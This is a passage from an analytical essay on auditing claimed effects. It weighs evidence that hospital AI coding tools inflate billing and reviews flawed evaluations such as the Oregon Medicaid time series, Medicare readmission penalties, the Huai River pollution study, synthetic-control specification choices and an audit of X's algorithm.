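Wennberg and colleagues describe transfusions as flat and conclude that recorded severity rose while the intensity of treatment did not. They estimate that this one code added $22 million to maternity spending over the period. They attribute about a fifth of the 9% rise in inpatient costs per member between 2023 and 2024 to more intensive coding. To calculate the cost of coding, they compare actual spending with what it would have been if the share of complex admissions had stayed at its 2022–23 level. This method counts any real increase in illness as coding.

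Transfusions in the high-growth hospitals rose by half. The study gives no confidence intervals, and because of rounding alone, the increase could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points.

The increase is still small beside a tripling of the anemia code. For a rough idea of how much of the tripling is unexplained, one can use the low-growth hospitals as a standard. In 2022 they recorded about 7.2 anemia codes for every transfusion. At that ratio, the high-growth hospitals would have coded anemia in 5.7% of maternity admissions in 2022 and 8.6% in 2025, compared with the 4.0% and 12.3% they actually coded. The 8.3-point rise then has three parts:

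- 1.7 points from catching up on anemia that they had failed to record in 2022
- 2.9 points that match the rise in transfusions
- 3.7 points of excess coding

Because of rounding, the excess could be from about 3 to 4.5 points. The calculation, which assumes that the low-growth hospitals coded correctly, suggests that fuller recording and upcoding may both have contributed.

Grouping the hospitals by their growth in the code is another problem because it guarantees that the code rises more in one group than in the other. It also tends to put hospitals whose first figures happened to be unusually low into the high-growth group, which did start at about half the level of the others. The researchers could have reduced this bias by choosing the groups from growth up to 2023 and comparing them only from 2024 onward.

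Grouping hospitals by AI adoption date would be better still, but the researchers did not have those dates and relied on national surveys and on press releases from vendors and hospitals. Digital Health Insights' *Is AI-driven coding fueling a rise in healthcare costs?* (2026) notes that the study does not identify which AI tools the hospitals used, if any. Two earlier studies that Wennberg and colleagues cite found similar upward shifts in coding between 2012 and 2019, before generative AI, so some of the rise might have happened without it.

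A transfusion is also a poor test of whether a patient had anemia. In the RACmonitor article, the billing specialist Cheryl Ericson explains that hospitals may report a secondary diagnosis if it required evaluation, tests, treatment, more nursing or a longer stay. Doctors first treat heavy bleeding with fluids and drugs that make the uterus contract. A hospital could therefore find and properly treat many more mild cases without giving more transfusions. Blood tests for hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, would show more directly whether more patients were anemic.

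Diagnoses that do not raise the payment could serve as a negative control. They make up about three-quarters of all codes, and a tool that simply records more thoroughly should add more of them too. If only codes that raise the payment increased, that would point to upcoding.

### An audit of one hospital system

One Blue Cross insurer went beyond claims data and audited maternity cases at a hospital system that the analysis had flagged as one of the largest outliers. Between 2022 and 2024, the system's use of the anemia code had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity admissions. Working with its own obstetrician, the insurer found that fewer than 20% of the cases met clinical criteria for the diagnosis.

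This is the strongest evidence of upcoding in the study, because fuller recording cannot explain a diagnosis that the patient's chart does not support. If the result holds for all patients with the code, fewer than 4.7% of maternity patients had a valid anemia diagnosis, and about 19 of the 23.5 percentage points were unjustified.

But Wennberg and colleagues do not report how many cases the insurer reviewed, how it selected them or exactly which criteria it applied. The reviewers worked for the insurer, which pays the bills. The study also gives no comparable result for 2022 or for another hospital system, so the audit does not show that coding accuracy had fallen. The audit covered only patients with the code, so it missed anyone whose anemia went unrecorded. It also does not show that AI suggested the codes, and this hospital system was an extreme outlier, so its results are a poor guide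 to other hospitals.

The insurers' publicity went further than the study. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* suggests that $663 million of inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending may be tied to AI-enabled coding. The association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* presents the $22 million for maternity care as the cost of a single year, but the study's figure covers the whole period.

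### The hospitals' side

The American Hospital Association represents the hospitals that receive the payments. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes the rise in coding to older and sicker patients, to simpler treatments moving out of hospitals and to changes in the coding rules. It also argues that AI helps hospitals code accurately.

A hospital's case-mix index averages the payment weights of its diagnosis-related groups, so more intensive coding raises the index even if patients are no sicker. The 5% rise in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024, which has been cited as evidence of sicker patients, could therefore reflect changes in coding. To tell the two apart, an auditor would need a measure that does not depend on billing codes, such as laboratory results.

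A change in patient mix is also a weak explanation for the maternity figures. Nearly all American births already took place in hospitals, and an aging population does not mean more new mothers with anemia. Ericson suggests that national safety measures made staff more alert to heavy bleeding, but use of the code barely changed in the low-growth hospitals. The auditor could test for a change in mix by comparing births of the same kind, such as first caesareans among mothers of similar age, before and after a hospital adopted its coding tool.

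Ericson works for Brundage Group, which advises hospitals on documentation and billing, but accepts that some consultants have stretched the definition of this anemia and that some hospitals may over-report it. The hospital association accuses insurers of upcoding too, citing an official finding that the practice contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to private Medicare plans. Those plans receive more money for members with more recorded illnesses. Both sides therefore have a financial interest in how illness is recorded, but the accusation against insurers is not evidence that the hospitals' codes are right.

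### Later studies

Niasse (2026), in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*, reports on a second Blue Cross study, released in September 2026. The study estimated that more complex billing cost the federation's insurers an extra $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023, and linked $653 million of this to secondary diagnoses. Among patients having major bowel surgery, codes for partial intestinal blockages rose 55% and codes for excess acid in the body rose 33% between early 2023 and late 2025. The insurers again found more anemia diagnoses without more transfusions.

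Blue Cross officials were cautious about the cause of the rise. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) reports that Luke Chalker, who oversees the association's data science, told CNBC that several factors contribute to it. *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026) quotes Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, who accepts that some of the coding may be correct but considers upcoding more likely, because similar hospitals with similar patients have diverged. That divergence is evidence against a national change in patients' health, but it could also arise if one hospital started keeping complete records before the other.

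Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the new diagnoses are legitimate but that some make no difference to the patient's care. Reviewers who checked only whether the patient had the condition would approve both kinds. They should also check whether the condition affected the patient's care, as the coding rules require.

BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee's *Why AI in medical billing matters for health care costs* reports that costs for a blood problem in new mothers rose by more than $2.6 million between 2021 and 2024, while the expected treatments stayed relatively flat. The insurer belongs to the same federation, so its result is not independent confirmation.

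Axios reports that insurers and health-care providers in a working group of the Peterson Health Technology Institute agreed that coding intensity had increased. HIT Consultant cites one health system from the institute's report that had 5% more visits at the highest level after it introduced scribes, and earned over $1,000 more per clinician each month. There was less agreement about the cause. LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that the companies selling the tools maintain that the tools correct years of incomplete records.

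### A design that could settle the question

To separate upcoding from accurate coding, researchers need a record of the visit that does not depend on the note or the bill. AI scribes can provide one because they work from a recording of the conversation. Dai and colleagues recommend random audits that compare the audio with the signed note, and Trilliant Health suggests using the recordings to check claims.

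The best study would randomly assign doctors to work without a scribe, with a scribe that only writes notes, or with one that also suggests codes. This is feasible, since *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working. With patients' consent, the researchers would record a sample of visits in every group. Reviewers paid by neither insurers nor hospitals would assign a billing level to each recorded visit without knowing which group it came from. The table shows two invented results.

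| Group | Billed at a high level | Reviewers' figure if recording improved | Reviewers' figure if doctors upcoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a scribe | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| With a scribe | 60% | 60% | 50% |

If the reviewers put both groups at 56%, then 6 of the 10 extra points would correct underbilling and 4 would be upcoding. With 2,000 visits in each group, the minimum detectable difference between two shares near 50% is about 4.4 points, so a study would need more visits to measure such a split, and more still because visits to the same doctor tend to be similar. Doctors may also describe their findings aloud when a scribe is listening, which would make those visits sound more complex, so the reviewers should use test results as well as the recording.

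For coding tools that hospitals already use, an auditor would need the date each hospital switched its tool on. Hospitals that had not yet switched theirs on would be the controls, as in other staggered rollouts. Independent reviewers would check random samples of maternity charts with and without the anemia code, from before and after that date. Better recording would reduce the number of anemic patients without the code. Upcoding would increase the number of patients with the code but no anemia, while the share of patients with low hemoglobin stayed the same.

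Insurers' attempts to limit their costs may provide another comparison. Dai and colleagues report that since October 2025 the insurer Cigna has automatically paid for many high-level visits at one level lower unless the notes clearly support the higher one. Advisory Board (2026) puts the average difference under such programs at $50 a visit. Most doctors also treat patients with other insurers, so an auditor could compare the levels the same doctors billed for the two groups before and after the change. If levels fell only for Cigna's patients, and those patients' conditions had not changed, the codes depended partly on who was paying. Some doctors might have stopped claiming levels they were entitled to, so reviewers would still have to check a sample of visits.

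## How past audits failed

### A time series with the wrong sign

In 2008 Oregon used a lottery to offer Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, to some of the uninsured adults on a waiting list of 90,000. The lottery worked as a randomized trial, and researchers later obtained the date of every visit its Portland-area entrants made to 12 emergency departments between 2007 and 2009. *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design* (Baicker and Svoronos, 2019) used these records to see what an evaluator without a control group would have concluded. It ran an interrupted time series on the roughly 9,600 winners alone, leaving out the 15,020 losers.

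| Method | Effect on emergency visits per person | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial | +0.101 | 0.029 |
| Interrupted time series | −0.280 | 0.087 |
| The same, adjusted for flu | −0.291 | 0.104 |
| The same, using each winner's own notification date | −0.228 | 0.056 |
| The same, with the sign-up weeks modeled separately | −0.069 | 0.083 |
| Plain before-and-after comparison | +0.037 | 0.012 |

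In the trial, winning the lottery raised emergency visits by about 10% over the following 19 months, but the time series showed a fall of more than a quarter.

The likely cause was how people joined the waiting list. Sign-up opened in January 2008, two months before the first draw. Hospitals were probably urging uninsured patients to apply, and people who had just been to an emergency department had good reason to. The list therefore filled with people who had recently needed care, and their visits spiked just before the launch. The spike did not bias the trial, because winners and losers shared it, but it tilted the pre-launch line in the time series upward. Economists call this problem Ashenfelter's dip, after a study of job-training programs whose participants had often just lost their jobs.

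In the published coefficients, visits dropped at the launch by 0.0008 per person per two weeks, and the trend then fell by a further 0.0003 every two weeks. Added up over the 41 two-week periods after the launch, the drop contributes −0.03 visits and the change in trend −0.25. Nearly nine-tenths of the wrong answer therefore came from extending the old tilted line. The plain comparison, which ignores trends, got the sign right.

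A company is also likely to buy a support assistant after a few bad months. Suppose the share of customers who did not return to support had been steady at 70%, then fell by a point a month for three months because of a faulty product, and recovered when the company fixed it. A trend line fitted to data that includes those three months predicts a further decline, so the recovery looks like a benefit of the assistant, and the auditor could miss real gaming.

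Baicker and Svoronos propose two checks that would have given a warning. The first searches the whole series for its strongest break without using the launch date. In Oregon, it found that break at 31 December 2007, when sign-up began. The second tests for breaks at many points along the series. It found 11 before the launch, which means the old trend was too unstable to extend.

The usual robustness checks would have been falsely reassuring. Three of the four versions of the time series showed a significant fall, because all three relied on the same distorted baseline. The length of the series also affected the result. Statewide data up to 2010 showed a sharp downward turn in emergency visits after 2008, but adding three more years made that turn disappear.

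The design does not always fail this badly. Baicker and Svoronos cite a reanalysis of trials of nine changes at health facilities, such as computer alerts for doctors. The time series largely agreed with the randomized result in all but one, and adding a comparison group fixed the exception. The reanalysis used a lenient standard, counting overlapping confidence intervals as agreement. Still, the contrast suggests that the design is most likely to mislead when people enter a program because of their recent outcomes. That risk is lower for an assistant that the company switches on for everyone than for one that customers choose to use.

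### Hospital readmissions and a longer claim form

In March 2010 Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which cuts Medicare payments to hospitals where unusually many patients are readmitted within 30 days. The penalties started in October 2012 and at first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. The program uses the readmission rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, as an indicator of the quality of care.

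The program soon looked like a success. *Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (Zuckerman, Sheingold and colleagues, 2016) used an interrupted time series covering 3,387 hospitals. Between 2007 and 2015, readmissions fell from 21.5% to 17.8% for the targeted conditions and from 15.3% to 13.1% for other conditions. They fell fastest just after the law passed.

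But Medicare had also changed its electronic claim form. Until the end of 2010, a claim had room for nine or ten diagnosis codes, and the new version had room for 25. *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions* (Ody, Msall and colleagues, 2019) found that 81% of admissions listed nine or ten diagnoses in November 2010. In January 2011, 15% did, and 70% listed eleven or more.

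Extra codes lower the adjusted rate even if nothing happens to the patients. The adjustment works roughly like this:

adjusted rate = average rate × (actual readmissions / predicted readmissions)

Suppose the average readmission rate is 20%, and 20 of 100 patients are readmitted, as the model predicted. The adjusted rate is 20%. If the same patients now have more diagnoses on file, the model may predict 22 readmissions, and the adjusted rate falls to 20% × 20/22, or 18.2%.

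Ody and colleagues recalculated the rates using only the first nine codes on each claim. With all the codes, the decline in the 30 months after the law passed was 1.04 percentage points a year faster than before. With nine codes, it was 0.54 points faster, 48% less. They do not regard the additional codes as gaming. The share of admissions with eight or fewer diagnoses hardly changed, and hospitals padding their records would presumably have added codes to those claims too. Better recording had changed an indicator, as it did with the billing codes in the previous section, but here it made hospitals look better at preventing readmissions.

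The first studies also argued that readmissions fell most for the conditions and hospitals that faced penalties. Those groups had started with higher rates. If one rate falls from 20% to 18% and another from 10% to 9%, both have fallen by a tenth, but a difference-in-differences in percentage points gives an effect of one point. When Ody and colleagues measured the declines in percentage terms, the targeted group's decline no longer differed significantly from that of either comparison group. They conclude that the program either had no effect or reduced readmissions everywhere by about half as much as earlier studies had estimated.

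Overestimating τ_M by a factor of two in a gaming audit would make an honest hospital appear to have delivered half of what it should.

The number of diagnoses per claim jumped within two months, so a monthly count would have exposed the problem. Keeping only the first few codes is a reasonable repair. Ody and Cutler (2019), in *The Medical Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*, discuss a comparison of three ways to handle the codes. Keeping every code made patients look sicker after the change, and keeping a random eight made them look healthier. Keeping the first eight worked best, because hospitals list the most important diagnoses first.

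### Patients who dropped out of the count

A returning patient can also spend a night or two in hospital "under observation", often on the same ward as admitted patients. Medicare treats this as outpatient care, so it does not count as a readmission. Observation stays after discharge rose from 2.6% to 4.7% for the targeted conditions, but Zuckerman and colleagues found no evidence that this explained the decline in readmissions, because the hospitals where observation stays rose most were not the ones where readmissions fell most.

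Earlier audits of hospital readmissions looked only at patients who came back. But observation stays were also replacing first admissions, and a patient whose first stay was under observation is left out of the readmission rate. *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* (Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 8.9 million hospital stays and counted observation stays both as first stays and as returns.

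| What counts as a hospital stay | Change, targeted conditions | Change, other conditions | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient admissions only | −1.48 points | −1.13 points | −0.35 (−0.59 to −0.11) |
| Inpatient and observation stays | −0.66 points | −0.76 points | +0.10 (−0.14 to 0.33) |

More than half of the fall in readmissions for the targeted conditions disappeared, and so did the program's apparent effect. When the researchers counted observation stays only as return stays, the difference between targeted and other conditions was −0.31 points, almost the same as in the first row. The apparent effect therefore depended mainly on which first stays the measure left out, and much less on hospitals relabeling returning patients.

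The growth in observation stays may also have little to do with gaming. Other Medicare rules at the time encouraged hospitals to use observation instead of admission, including audits that refused payment for short admissions. For conditions without a readmission penalty, observation stays grew from 14.1% to 21.3% of hospital stays. MedPAC's *Mandated report* (2018), by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, found similar growth among patients with no recent admission and concluded that observation had offset only a small share of the fall in readmissions.

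One of Sabbatini and colleagues' results complicates their conclusion. In the first 30 months after the law passed, the annual decline in readmissions for the targeted conditions sped up by 0.41 points excluding observation stays and by 0.39 points including them. Observation stays therefore account for hardly any of the initial acceleration, though they account for part of the long-run decline. The longer claim form does not explain the acceleration either, because the researchers limited the records to nine diagnoses per claim.

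Auditors can check for this failure by counting everyone who comes to the hospital, however their visit is classified, before and after the policy. The official measure still includes only inpatient readmissions (Pyakuryal, Pudasainee and colleagues, 2025, *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*). It misses about 23% of returns to hospital within 30 days, according to *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays*.

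### Hospitals that would have improved anyway

Hospitals penalized in the first year of Medicare's readmissions program improved more than the others. The penalties may have helped, but Medicare had imposed them for high readmission rates in earlier years, and some of those rates were high by chance. Joshi, Nuckols and colleagues (2019), in *Regression to the Mean in the Medicare Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, measured how much of the improvement came from such rates returning toward their usual level. They used the program's own score, which is a hospital's readmissions divided by the number expected for similar patients. A score above 1 brings a penalty.

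For heart failure, the average score of penalized hospitals fell from 1.086 to 1.038 over three years, while the average score of the others rose from 0.917 to 0.957. Joshi and colleagues then repeated the analysis on a period before the program, as if penalties had existed then. The average score of the hospitals that would have been penalized fell from 1.089 to 1.044, almost the same improvement. Across the conditions they studied, Joshi and colleagues attribute 74% to 87% of the penalized hospitals' gains to regression to the mean. Ody and Cutler read the remaining effect as about 0.35 percentage points.

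An auditor would face the same problem if the support company had given its assistant first to the teams with the lowest resolved share last quarter. A simple placebo test is to pick the worst teams from a quarter two years earlier and measure how much they improved without the assistant.

Gupta's *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (2021) reaches a more favorable conclusion, attributing two-thirds of the fall in readmissions to hospitals' responses to the penalty. Ody and Cutler explain that an earlier version of the study exploited a flaw in the program's formula. Poorer patients are readmitted more often, but the formula did not adjust for income, so hospitals with many poor patients were more likely to face penalties. Serving a poor area is a lasting characteristic rather than a run of bad luck, which protects the estimate from regression to the mean. The estimate is still valid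 only if these hospitals would not have improved faster than others without the penalties. MedPAC cites evidence that they did improve faster, which could reflect the penalties or something else happening in those hospitals.

Ody and Cutler, who both worked on the study of diagnosis codes, think the program probably had a small, favorable effect, preventing between one readmission per 300 admissions and one per 100. That seems a fair reading of the comparisons between hospitals, although their commentary came before the observation-stay results.

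### The dispute over deaths

If hospitals had avoided readmissions by turning sick people away, we would expect more patients to have died. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues, 2018) examined 8.3 million hospital stays and compared the change in death rates between successive 30-month periods with the change before the program. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more the death rate within 30 days of discharge rose than the earlier trend implied.

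| Condition | After the announcement | After penalties began |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | +0.22 | +0.25 |
| Pneumonia | +0.22 | +0.40 |
| Heart attack | −0.26 | No significant change |

The increases in deaths after discharge occurred mainly among patients who died without being readmitted, which fits the suspicion that hospitals were keeping them out. But when the researchers counted deaths within 45 days of *admission*, they found no significant increase associated with the penalties for any condition. Some deaths may have shifted from the hospital to the weeks after discharge, which would raise the post-discharge count even if no more patients died overall.

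*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* (Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues, 2018) fitted monthly trends to similar data and found no change in the slope of post-discharge deaths at either date. Deaths after heart failure had been rising since 2007, well before the law. The paper concludes there is no evidence of harm.

That is weaker than evidence of no harm. For heart failure, the slope after the announcement rose by 0.006 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.002 to 0.015. At the top of that interval, deaths would average about 0.22 points above the old trend over the 30 months, which is the increase Wadhera and colleagues reported. The two results are therefore just about compatible, and an equivalence test with a bound of 0.2 points would have been inconclusive.

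In Khera and colleagues' figures, the in-hospital death rate after a heart attack was falling by 0.021 percentage points a month until the law passed. The decline then stopped, and it resumed when the penalties began. By the end of the pause, the rate was about 0.6 points above the extended trend. Heart failure shows a smaller pause of the same kind, and both changes in slope are statistically significant. The program probably did not cause these pauses, because harm from penalties should not have ended when hospitals began to pay them. The pauses are therefore a reason to doubt that the earlier trends would have continued without the program, and the same doubt applies to the trends in post-discharge deaths.

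By contrast, MedPAC found that risk-adjusted deaths fell for all three conditions between 2010 and 2016, and that hospitals with larger reductions in readmissions tended to have slightly larger reductions in deaths. Gupta found that the penalties lowered deaths from heart attacks. Unadjusted deaths from heart failure did rise, which MedPAC attributes to hospitals starting to treat milder cases without admitting them. First admissions for heart failure fell by 14% per person, so the patients still admitted were sicker.

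This explanation is plausible, but MedPAC's risk adjustment may have the same flaw that undermined the first readmission studies. If hospitals record more diagnoses, the predicted number of deaths rises and the adjusted rate falls, even if patients are no sicker. MedPAC accepts that coding may account for part of the recorded increase in severity. Counting deaths among everyone who had heart failure at the start of each year, admitted or not, would avoid problems from changes in both coding and who is admitted. On the present evidence, a large increase in deaths is unlikely, but a small increase for heart failure remains possible.

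### The curve at the Huai River

For decades the Chinese government provided free coal for winter heating in cities north of the Huai River but not south of it. *Evidence on the impact of sustained exposure to air pollution on life expectancy from China's Huai River policy* (Chen, Ebenstein and colleagues, 2013) used the river as the cutoff in a regression discontinuity, with latitude as the running variable. It estimated that airborne particles were far more concentrated just north of the river and that people there lived 5.5 years less (95% interval 0.8 to 10.2 years).

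The estimate came from a cubic curve fitted to cities across the country. Gelman and Zelizer (2015), in *Evidence on the Deleterious Impact of Sustained Use of Polynomial Regression on Causal Inference*, objected that the large jump depended on that curve. With a straight line, the estimated loss was much smaller and no longer statistically significant. The cubic bent sharply near the river, where the data gave little reason for a bend, and the large jump offset that bend.

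Flexible curves are erratic near a cutoff because their estimates are least precise at the ends. For evenly spread data, the standard error of a fitted polynomial at its endpoint is proportional to its degree plus one, so separate cubics have twice the standard error of separate straight lines. In the support example, the standard error of the jump in the outcome would rise from 1.3 points to 2.6, and one audit in 20 would report a jump of more than 5 points where none exists. A researcher who can also choose the degree after seeing the results has several chances to find a false jump.

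Ebenstein, Fan and colleagues (2017), a team that overlaps with the first, studied the river again using newer data from more places and local linear regression. In *New evidence on the impact of sustained exposure to air pollution on life expectancy from China's Huai River Policy*, they estimated a loss of 3.1 years, with an interval from 1.3 to 4.9. This estimate is more precise than the first but only a little over half as large, so it supports the direction of the original claim but not its size. Better curve-fitting cannot show whether anything else changes at the river, which is also a traditional dividing line between northern and southern China.

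A plot of the raw averages with several fitted lines would have shown the warning sign in 2013. An auditor should not rely on a jump that appears only when the fitted curve bends next to the cutoff.

### Choosing among synthetic controls

Researchers who use a synthetic control still choose which features of the past the weights should match, even though Abadie's limits on the weights were supposed to leave them little discretion. They can match every month before the launch, only the most recent half of those months, or the average over the whole period. Each choice can produce different weights, a different estimate and a different p-value.

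Ferman, Pinto and Possebom (2020), in *Cherry Picking with Synthetic Controls*, simulated data in which the treatment had no effect and ran several common specifications on each dataset. A researcher who commits to one specification should get a false positive 5% of the time. With pre-treatment records as short as those in many published studies, the rate could more than double for a researcher who could report whichever specification found an effect. Seven independent attempts would produce at least one false positive 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30%, of the time. The actual rate is lower because the specifications share most of their data. With very long records, the problem fades for specifications that match many separate periods, but it may persist for those that match only an average.

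Suppose five reasonable specifications for Ireland give shortfalls of 6.7, 2.4, 1.8, 1.0 and 0.6 points, an average of 2.5. An auditor could make a strong accusation by publishing only the 6.7, and the company could defend itself by publishing only the 0.6. The auditor can instead report all five and base the permutation test on an average, calculating each country's test statistic under every specification, averaging the results for each country and ranking the countries by that average. This produces a single p-value, so nobody can pick the most favorable of five. If the plan named one specification in advance, its result remains the main one, and a wide spread among the other four shows how sensitive that result is to the choice of specification.

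### A sudden change on X

Audits of platform algorithms often have to rely on public engagement counts. *A computational analysis of potential algorithmic bias on platform X during the 2024 US election* (Graham and Andrejevic, 2024) compared engagement with posts by Elon Musk, who owns X, and posts by other prominent accounts. It found a structural break around 13 July 2024, after which views of Musk's posts rose by 138% and reposts by 238%, more than for the other accounts. In a second comparison, Republican-leaning accounts gained views relative to Democratic-leaning ones, but not reposts or likes. Graham and Andrejevic take this pattern as a sign that X may have adjusted its algorithm to favor Musk and perhaps Republicans.

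The date is a weakness because on 13 July a gunman shot Donald Trump at a rally and Musk endorsed Trump. Public interest in Musk and in Republican politicians would have surged regardless of platform or algorithm. The other accounts are a poor control because the news did not affect interest in all of them equally. The analysis also located the break in the data before connecting it to a cause. In Oregon, a similar search correctly found the largest change in the series, but the policy had not caused that change.

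If views of Musk's posts rose by 138% and reposts by 238%, reposts per view rose by about 42%. An algorithm change that only showed his posts to more people would probably have lowered that ratio, because the additional viewers would be less keen than the followers who already saw them. Greater public interest therefore probably explains at least part of the rise. It is harder to explain the result for Republican accounts this way, because their relative gain was in views alone, which is what a change in X's recommendations would produce.

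An auditor could separate the two explanations by comparing the same people's posts on another platform in the same weeks, or by looking only at posts unrelated to the election. A surge that also appears elsewhere cannot be due to X's algorithm. X could answer the question directly from its ranking logs.

### Symptoms and checks

| Failure | Visible symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| People joined because of a recent bad spell (Oregon) | A spike or dip just before the launch | Search for the strongest break without using the launch date |
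| The records changed (diagnosis codes) | A sudden jump in the number of fields per record | Recalculate with only the fields available throughout |
| Cases moved out of the count (observation stays) | A neighboring category grows as the indicator improves | Count every case, under any label |
| The worst performers were treated first (penalized hospitals) | The best performers get worse at the same time | Select the worst performers from an earlier period and follow them |
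| The groups started at different levels (targeted conditions) | An effect in percentage points but not in percentages | Run the analysis both ways |
| The curve created the jump (Huai River) | The fitted line bends sharply beside the cutoff | Fit straight lines close to the cutoff |
| The analyst chose the specification afterwards (synthetic control) | Only one version is published | Report every reasonable version and test their average |
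| Other news broke on the same day (X) | The break coincides with a major event | Look for the same break where the system does not operate |
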